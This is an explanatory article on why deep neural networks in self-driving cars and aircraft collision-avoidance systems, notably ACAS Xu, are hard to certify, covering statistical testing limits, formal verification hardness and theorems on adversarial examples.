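# Explainability and Robustness Limits of Deep Neural Networks in Autonomous Driving and Aircraft Control

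## Neural networks in cars and aircraft, and what safety engineering requires of them

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers choose its general form, and a training procedure sets the thousands or billions of numbers inside it. Carmakers and robotaxi companies use such networks to recognise road users, forecast where they will go and steer around them. Aerospace engineers have built networks that find a runway in a camera image or advise an aircraft to turn away from other traffic. A wrong output in any of these uses can kill people, so someone must decide what evidence is sufficient before a network goes into service.

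That decision is hard for two reasons. First, nobody can test a network on every input it might receive, so its robustness remains uncertain. Robustness is the degree to which a network's output stays correct when something disturbs its input or when the input differs from the training data. Second, nobody can tell from the numbers inside a network why it gave one output and not another. This is the problem of explainability, the degree to which people can learn, in terms they can use, why a network produced an output.

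### How a deep network works

A network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of simple units. The input layer holds the data as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the distance to another aircraft. Every unit in the next layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write this step in *Reluplex* as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where V_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i is the grid of weights leading into it, and B_i is the list of biases. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with more than about two of them counts as deep.

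Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value of a number. One unit has a weight of 1, the other has a weight of −1, and the network adds their outputs. For an input of 3 the units output 3 and 0, and for −3 they output 0 and 3, so the sum is 3 both times. The input turns each unit on or off, and for any fixed combination of on and off units, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A network can represent complex functions when it has many of these units.

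The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples with known answers, measures how far its outputs are from those answers (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Engineers then expect the network to generalise, that is, to behave correctly on inputs that weren't in the training data, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee this.

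### What networks do in a car

In a 2025 talk, a Waymo researcher divided a driving system's work into three jobs, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. Perception identifies what is around the car now, prediction forecasts what will be there next, and planning chooses turns, acceleration and steering. If a separate module does each job, engineers can inspect the data passed between modules, such as a list of nearby cyclists and their positions.

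End-to-end driving removes those checkpoints by using one trained model to turn sensor data directly into a path or control commands. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the classic small example, built at NVIDIA. The team recorded about 72 hours of human driving, kept only the stretches where the driver was following a lane, and trained a network of 250,000 parameters to reproduce the steering from camera images. They added artificially shifted and rotated images to teach the network to recover from bad positions. On a typical New Jersey drive, it steered for about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. Its early layers responded to road edges, although nobody had labelled any for it. Because the network was trained end to end, the team could not clearly separate the part that extracts features from the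 image from the part that steers.

Current systems are far larger and mix the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model with a fast component that fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into objects and other features, and a slower vision-language model, which processes both images and text, for scenes that need more interpretation. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) describes a further component that turns the output of both into driving actions and predictions of what other road users will do. The vision-language component resembles how Tesla and the British developer Wayve describe their own systems, according to the Understanding AI newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The separate fast component makes Waymo's system a hybrid.

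### What networks do in an aircraft

Aviation has adopted neural networks more slowly. Engineers have used small networks for regression in aircraft design and control since the 1990s. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) surveys more recent work, including visual landing guidance, runway detection, reading runway signs and spotting debris on the runway. Learned flight control remains experimental. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transportation library, lists autonomous flight control among the promising uses and describes uncertainty about how to certify it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes one of the first networks to go through an approval process, a compact network from the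 avionics maker Collins Aerospace. Its role is deliberately limited to recommending a cruising altitude, which the pilot is free to ignore.

Collision avoidance is more demanding, and the example researchers know best is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on turns to avoid an intruder. Its designers computed the best advisory for a vast grid of possible encounters and stored the scores in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version of the table already reduced by a factor of 180. It still held five scores for each of 120 million encounter states, and these 600 million numbers took up more than 2 gigabytes. They put the practical limit for older certified avionics at about 120 megabytes, and certifying new computer hardware is slow and expensive, so they trained neural networks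 to approximate the table.

A single large network did the job but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. The team therefore split the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five possible previous advisories. Each network takes five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
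- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

Each network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The networks in public use have six hidden layers of 50 units, for a total of 300 ReLUs. Each has 13,305 weights and biases, and all 45 networks together have about 600,000, which fit into 2.4 megabytes. Julian and colleagues describe a version with 45 units per layer.

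How accurately the networks reproduce the tables depends on the advisory. Julian and colleagues found that their large network, when trained with a standard mean squared error loss, preserved the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often close together. A loss that penalized errors more heavily when they were likely to change the ranking raised this to 90–94%. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 small networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the table in 92–99% of states where its advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it called for a turn. The two studies used different networks and tables of different sizes, so they do not show that splitting the network caused the lower agreement.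 When most states are uneventful, a high average accuracy can hide frequent errors in the states that require a turn. The tables remain the operational logic of ACAS Xu, while the networks are a prototype that became a standard test case, first for the formal proofs of Katz and colleagues.

### How many inputs there are

A small colour image, 200 pixels wide and 66 high with three colour values per pixel, holds 200 × 66 × 3 = 39,600 numbers. If each is an 8-bit value, it can take 256 levels, so there are 256 to the power 39,600 possible images, or about 10 to the power 95,366. A computer checking a billion images every second since the beginning of the universe would have checked fewer than 10 to the power 27 by now.

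Nearly all of those images are random noise that no camera on a road will record, so a car has to handle far fewer images than the figure suggests. But nobody can list the images that matter, because nobody can write a rule that separates road scenes from the rest.

ACAS Xu looks more manageable because its tables have a finite number of entries, and a computer can compare a network with every one of them. Christensen and colleagues did this for simplified open-source systems related to ACAS Xu. But real distances and angles vary continuously, and agreement at two neighbouring grid points does not prove anything about the network's output between them.

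Reasoning about all the points at once requires considering which of the 300 ReLUs are on and which are off. There are up to 2^300 such patterns, about 2 × 10^90, and each gives a separate weighted sum to check. This too is an upper limit, since some patterns may never occur. In the sign-stripping example above, two ReLUs could form four patterns, but no input turns both on. The hard part is finding out which patterns can occur without checking them all.

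### What conventional safety software offers

Aviation software engineers break the written requirements for an aircraft into requirements for each system, then for each piece of software, and finally into lines of code. They record which requirement each line serves, and a reviewer can read and follow the code. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

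How much of this work a project needs depends on the consequences of a system failure. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for large aeroplanes, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sorts failure conditions by severity and assigns a probability to each class. It accompanied the system-safety rule published on 27 August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The last column below adds each class's usual development assurance level, which is aviation's grade for how rigorous development must be.

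| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
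| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The top row is the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

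These numbers suit parts that wear out or break, but not design mistakes. Under the FAA's definitions, an error in requirements, design or implementation may cause a failure but does not count as one. Engineers once found such errors by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems, and lets applicants rely on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors that is more rigorous where the consequences are worse. A network that gives a wrong advisory on hardware that is working properly is much more like a design error than a broken part. Development assurance therefore has to catch the error, but it is based on the assumption that people wrote the software.

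### Where learned software breaks the pattern

SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. Its first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compared existing standards with how engineers develop learned software. The committee's later slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarize the mismatch as three gaps. A new standard, still a draft in autumn 2026, is meant to close them.

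For neural networks, data replaces written requirements. Nobody can specify a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so a collection of labelled pictures serves as the specification, and anything missing from the collection is missing from the specification. ACAS Xu has an unusual advantage over a pedestrian detector because its original table states the right answer for every grid point.

People cannot understand a neural network by reading its parameters, even when the network is small. The 13,305 parameters of an ACAS Xu network would fit on a few dozen sheets of paper, but a reviewer who read them all would still not know when the network advises a left turn. Katz and colleagues regard manual reasoning about large networks as impossible.

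Engineers also cannot trace a network's learned parameters to specific functions, as they can point to the lines of conventional code that handle a head-on encounter. When Julian and colleagues deleted a network's least important connections a few at a time, its advisories changed sporadically across the whole range of encounters, because a weight in an early layer can affect every value after it. Structural coverage is almost uninformative for a related reason. Every input passes through the whole network, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note.

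### Terms for failures and for checks

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a network as robust at an input x with correct label y if it outputs y for every input x′ within a small distance ε of x. For example, an ACAS Xu network is robust at a given encounter if its advisory stays right when the measured distance to the intruder is off by up to 50 feet. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the network get it wrong. The paper shows a dashboard-camera picture in which turning one pixel green changes the network's answer from red traffic light to green.

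Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a network and the data it receives in use. A small ε can't describe this difference, because the new input may lie far from every training example. Bojarski and colleagues gave their steering network a picture of a forest with no road in it. The early layers produced mostly noise, but the network would still have output a steering angle. Waymo (2026) cites situations far outside the driving system's usual training data as a reason for adding the vision-language model.

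The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a camera-based landing aid, it might be daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility. Engineers only have to show that a system works within its domain, but distribution shift can still happen there, for example if the domain includes rain and hardly any training images show it.

For explainability, Europe's aviation regulator EASA asks for understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system reaches its results, with detail and timing suited to the person who needs it. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that this covers two audiences. A pilot has seconds to judge an advisory, while an engineer or accident investigator has months. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) includes a typical driving example, a method that marks the parts of a road image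 that most influence a network's steering. Such techniques, which score how much each part of an input contributed to an output, are called attribution methods.

Testing checks a system's outputs on chosen inputs. Engineers tested the ACAS Xu networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient to rule out faults on the inputs in between. Formal verification proves that a stated property, though no other, holds for every input in a defined set. One such property is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead.

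### A network's error and a system's failure

A wrong output from a network does not necessarily cause an accident. Kwiatkowska and Zhang remark that the misread traffic light is dangerous if the car has no fallback. The same error might have no consequence if the car has a map or a second sensor, or if another car is stopped in front of it.

Counting a network's errors against its specification does not give the system's accident rate, and can even make the safer system look worse. In the first ACAS Xu trial by Julian and colleagues, the single large network disagreed with the table on the best advisory in 2% of states. Yet over 1.5 million simulated encounters, the aircraft came dangerously close less often with the network (1.27 times per 10,000 encounters) than with the table (1.55 times). Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network varying smoothly between grid points, whereas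 the table jumps to the nearest entry. The system also issues a new advisory every second, so a poor one can soon be replaced.

If a sensor in a collision-avoidance system reports the wrong speed for an intruding aircraft, even a flawless network will give an advisory that fits the reported speed rather than the real one. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) therefore divides research on proving safety into work on the network alone and work on the network together with the physics of the vehicle it controls. The combined problem is harder because each output changes the vehicle's motion, which changes the network's next input.

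## How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs

The most direct way to find out how safe a vehicle is, with its network and physics tested together, is to run it and count the failures. This requires a great deal of testing, but no understanding of the network's weights.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial could be a mile, a flight hour or a single image, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n passes and no failures wants to know how large p could still be. Any value of p that makes (1 − p)^n smaller than 0.05 would have required better than 1-in-20 luck, and the tester can reject it with 95% confidence. The largest value that survives satisfies

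(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

The rule gives 3 billion failure-free hours for aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying nonstop would need about 342,000 years to log them.

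Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015, though driverless fleets have grown far larger since.

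The 275 million miles is a minimum that applies only if nobody dies during the test. If the test plan allows for one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

### Showing that a car beats human drivers

A car 20% safer than human drivers would also usually fail the zero-failure test, because it would still have a 91% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. To show that such a car is better, testers have to use a test that allows for deaths and compares the car's death rate with that of human drivers.

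Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes far more driving because the difference has to stand out from chance variation. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it takes about 11 billion miles for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer car about 99. The car's count would vary by chance by about 10 either way, so the gap of 25 is just large enough. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

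| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes more testing on roads where fatal accidents are rarer. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.62 billion test kilometres are needed for an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. Human drivers would have about ten fatal accidents over that distance, so the car would need to have four or fewer for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Even a car with half the human rate would have less than a 50% chance of meeting that threshold.

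The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock note that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because vehicles improved, and that many injuries and crashes go unreported.

### Why testing cannot reach aviation's failure rates

Software is either right or wrong on any given input, but it can still have a failure probability because the outside world supplies inputs at random and some of them trigger errors. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, explained this in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They then considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which means an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000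 copies.

They also examined two proposed shortcuts. The first was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years because the remaining bugs cause failures so rarely.

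The second shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, a system that runs once a second fails only about once in 100 million hours. If the failures aren't independent, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly.

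Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that such joint failures can occur because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two networks trained on the same road images could likewise share hard cases.

### How much prior belief it would take

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with each hour of testing. For an observer who starts with no opinion, they derived a simple result. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

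t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer must see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of lasting a billion more.

An observer who is already confident in a system can accept less testing, so they calculated how confident that observer must be. In their example, the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. The observer must believe before the test that the chance is already 46%, because a failure-free test raises it only to 50%.

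Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as a good development process or a proof, could justify a strong prior belief, but they doubted that it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. One alternative is to design the system so that its software does not need such a low failure rate. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, for example, no one could assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

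In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier conclusion but rejected the common reading that it set a fixed numerical limit. What testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford.

### The assumptions behind the count

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but consecutive miles on the same dry motorway are not independent, and neither are consecutive video frames. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled a component whose success on one decision can depend on the previous one. When a cautious assessor had some doubt about independence, the confidence they could justify rose with the first failure-free decisions and later fell towards zero. An unreliable system would also produce a very long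 failure-free run if it stayed in easy conditions.

The count also assumes that test conditions match those in use. A failure rate applies to a system in a particular environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Even a representative test gives weak evidence about rare conditions. If 1% of a car's miles are in snow, a test of 275 million miles without a death includes only 2.75 million miles in snow. By the rule of three, the death rate in snow could still be 100 times the human average.

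Simulation can supply more test hours, including more in snow, but according to the 2011 article, confidence in the results then depends on whether the simulator and the program that judges the test results are correct.

### What happens when the network changes

All these calculations apply to one fixed version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini observed that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix from operation alone except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

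Retraining makes this worse because it can change every weight and the effects can appear anywhere, as they did when Julian and colleagues deleted connections from their network. A retrained network may do better on the cases that prompted the change but worse on others that nobody rechecked. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit their results to the period between significant updates, which include further training and even a change to the network's alarm threshold.

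Some of the old evidence still counts if the developer can argue that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Statisticians have worked out how much counts under various assumptions. The developer's argument needs its own evidence, such as the record of earlier updates. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good updates, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next one falls short.

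Frequent updates can therefore keep a fleet from finishing its test. Kalra's 10,000 cars need six weeks to cover 275 million miles, so a company that retrains its network every month would never cover that distance on one version.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

When testing produces few or no failures, a Bayesian result depends heavily on the prior belief, and nobody can justify every detail of a prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as 90% confidence that a car's fatality rate is at most one hundredth of the human rate. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least confidence after testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to autonomous cars and compared the results with RAND's.

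For a test without failures, the worst prior has just two possibilities. With 90% probability the car's failure rate is exactly the target, ε. With 10% probability it is just above the acceptable limit, b, where an unsafe car has its best chance of a clean record. Salako and Muhammad's general formula then gives the confidence after n clean miles as

0.9(1 − ε)^n / [0.9(1 − ε)^n + 0.1(1 − b)^n]

With b set to the human fatality rate and ε to one hundredth of it, this reaches 95% confidence after about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. The saving comes entirely from the assessor's initial belief. If the assessor starts out only 50% confident, the requirement goes back up to 273 million miles, and at 10% it is 476 million.

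In aviation, a strong initial belief that a system is safe saves too little testing to matter. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that a system fails less than once in 100 billion hours would still need about 755 million failure-free hours to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in a billion hours. There is also reason to distrust such beliefs. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts from the premise that expensive analyses claiming very improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

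Salako and Muhammad found that an analysis that looks cautious can be too optimistic if a company's failure log lacks detail. A safety monitor can fail by braking when there is no hazard or by missing a real one. If the log counts failures without giving their type, an assessor can regain confidence after a single failure with a finite amount of further failure-free operation. If the log gives the type, and the assessor can't rule out that this type should have been almost impossible, worst-case confidence drops to zero and no amount of failure-free operation restores it.

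### Counting more frequent events

Another reply is to measure leading indicators, which are events that are more common than deaths and may predict them, such as minor crashes or hard braking. Soon after RAND's report appeared, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, proposed counting crashes. He read RAND's graph as showing that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal, whoever is driving.

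This is a practical way to detect a bad system early. It is evidence about deaths only if the ratio of deaths to crashes stays the same, and a network may not crash in the same way as a person. It could avoid most low-speed bumps but occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian at full speed, and pedestrians are more likely than car occupants to die in a collision. An early study of Google's fleet, which Kalra and Paddock cite, suggested fewer crashes with only property damage but was inconclusive about injuries and deaths.

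### Statistical certificates for black-box networks

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that requires no access to a network's weights. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then tests the network in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of inputs that the network classifies correctly, such as images with pedestrians.
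2. Disturb each input at random many times, and record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check that these scores follow a normal distribution, rescaling them if necessary, and use the fitted curve to estimate how often a disturbance would cause an error.
4. Average the estimates over all the inputs and add a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

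The network passes if the result is below the authority's limit. The procedure is meant to guarantee, with a chosen confidence such as 99%, that the true failure rate within the stated range of disturbances is no higher than the certified one. After an update, the developer can rerun the whole procedure automatically. On small ACAS Xu networks, the estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours.

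The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar scenes or deliberate attacks, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The formal guarantee also fails if the scores are not normally distributed. The sample includes only images that the network classifies correctly, so the certificate leaves out every pedestrian the network misses in an undisturbed image.

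Levy and Perl use aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour in a worked example on automatic braking, but they report no measured failure rate for it. Their method measures errors per image, so at ten images a second, the hourly target would require a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. Even for 10⁻⁹ per image, the fitted curve would have to be accurate six standard deviations from its centre, where an ordinary sample has no data. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ sampled inputs to bring the margin down to 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence. The rule of three, adjusted to 99% confidence, requires 4.6 billion inputs with no failures.

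## Mathematical limits on proving networks correct and robust

A mathematical proof could replace billions of test samples because it covers every input in a set at once. But the proof may take too long to find, the network may not have the desired property, or nobody may be able to write the property down.

### The verification problem

Verifying a neural network f means deciding whether its output f(x) has a required property for every input x in a set X. Verification programs usually search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. If a program proves that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

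Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks in this form. One of them concerns an intruder that is approaching head-on, and its set X contains every encounter that meets these conditions:

- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- Its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost exactly the opposite way.
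- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's is at least 960.

ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest score, so the property is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. All these conditions are linear inequalities, which compare a weighted sum with a constant.

### Encoding a logic puzzle in a network

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would lead to fast methods for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

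The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has a set of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of values makes every clause true. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, so "not C" becomes 1 − C. A clause with terms a, b and c becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

If all three terms are 0, the result is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. The network then adds up the results for all m clauses, and its output can reach m only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly check whether the output can reach m would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

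This works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Setting every input to 0.5 would make every clause true, even in a puzzle with no solution. Katz and colleagues therefore added ReLUs meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these ReLUs allow every value in between. Sälzer and Lange instead used ReLUs that compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

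Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the argument that a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly. Katz and colleagues had not ruled out that a counterexample could take an enormous number of digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead proposed which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once that pattern is fixed, the network computes a weighted sum, and standard methods quickly find a counterexample that fits the pattern or show that there is none.

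Finally, they proved that the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer. For a puzzle with n variables, each between 0 and 1, their network sums |x − ½| over the variables and subtracts ReLU(1 − a − b − c) for each clause. Each variable contributes at most ½, which it reaches only at 0 or 1, and each clause subtracts something unless it is true. The output can therefore reach n/2 only if the puzzle has a solution. The problem remains hard even if every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1.

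### What hardness means for a particular network

NP-completeness concerns methods that must work on every network. If no fast method exists, any verifier that is always correct will take impractically long on some networks, but these may be networks that encode logic puzzles rather than ones trained to avoid aircraft. When Katz and colleagues ran their verifier on ACAS Xu, it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which cut the number of possibilities by a factor of ten or more. Choosing a small set X also helps, because fewer ReLUs can switch on or off within it.

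A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists may be far longer. Sälzer and Lange note that the "for all inputs" version of the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that some properties that hold for all inputs probably have no short proof.

Engineers can also settle for an incomplete verifier. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that this kind of verifier replaces the network with a simpler approximation. It runs in reasonable time and never approves a false property, but it may return "unknown" for a true one. They add that researchers don't yet know exactly how hard verification is for networks that use smooth functions instead of ReLUs.

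### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

No verifier can prove that a network is robust if it isn't, and several theorems suggest that networks with many inputs cannot be robust. The best-known argument concerns points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Each point is a list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1, so the average square is 1/n and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. In 500 dimensions, that is about 0.045. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction is north.

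Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of this sphere. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they form a cap around one pole. A cap that holds 1% of the points starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. A typical point is near the equator, so it is only about 0.10 from the nearest error, although two random points are about 1.41 apart.

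Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a theorem. For a classifier with accuracy p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal distribution needs to include a share p of its values. Improving accuracy barely helps. With one error in a million, Φ⁻¹(p) is 4.75 and the distance is 0.21, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles it. In 39,600 dimensions, the size of the small camera image described earlier, a 1% error rate gives a distance of 0.012.

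These errors are close but very hard to reach by chance. A step of length 0.1 in a random direction changes the height by only about 0.005, so an attacker has to know which direction to take.

To test the theorem, Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points, so by the rule of three its error rate was below about 1.5 in 10 million. Yet a program that searched along the inner sphere, where the correct answer is always the same, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. Even a very long test on random inputs can therefore miss errors close to almost every input.

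The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over the sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. It does not apply to a perfect classifier, and the team trained one using a network whose units square their inputs.

### From the sphere to images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version that does not depend on the error rate. They considered any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. A random point from that class is either misclassified or within ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

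1 − 0.63 × V × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here V measures how concentrated the class is. It is the class's highest density divided by the density of an even spread. If two classes each fill half of a 500-dimensional sphere, V is 2, and at least 90% of points are within 0.1 of a point with the other label. This holds even for a perfect classifier, because the two halves touch and a small step can change the correct label. By contrast, a tiny change does not normally turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road.

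They proved a similar result for images, treating each pixel value as a number between 0 and 1, but its guarantee weakens rapidly as a class becomes more concentrated. For example, a class of images with 39,600 pixel values might use only half the range of each. If a classifier assigns that class to half of all possible images, the formula guarantees nothing for disturbances smaller than about 66, even though two random images from the class are only about 41 apart. Real images are more concentrated still, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

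A large number of pixels does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by copying each pixel several times, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the size of the disturbance is scaled to match. They concluded that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is ill-posed because the limit depends on the data, the attacker and the distance measure. Nobody can calculate the limit for real images, because their exact distribution is unknown.

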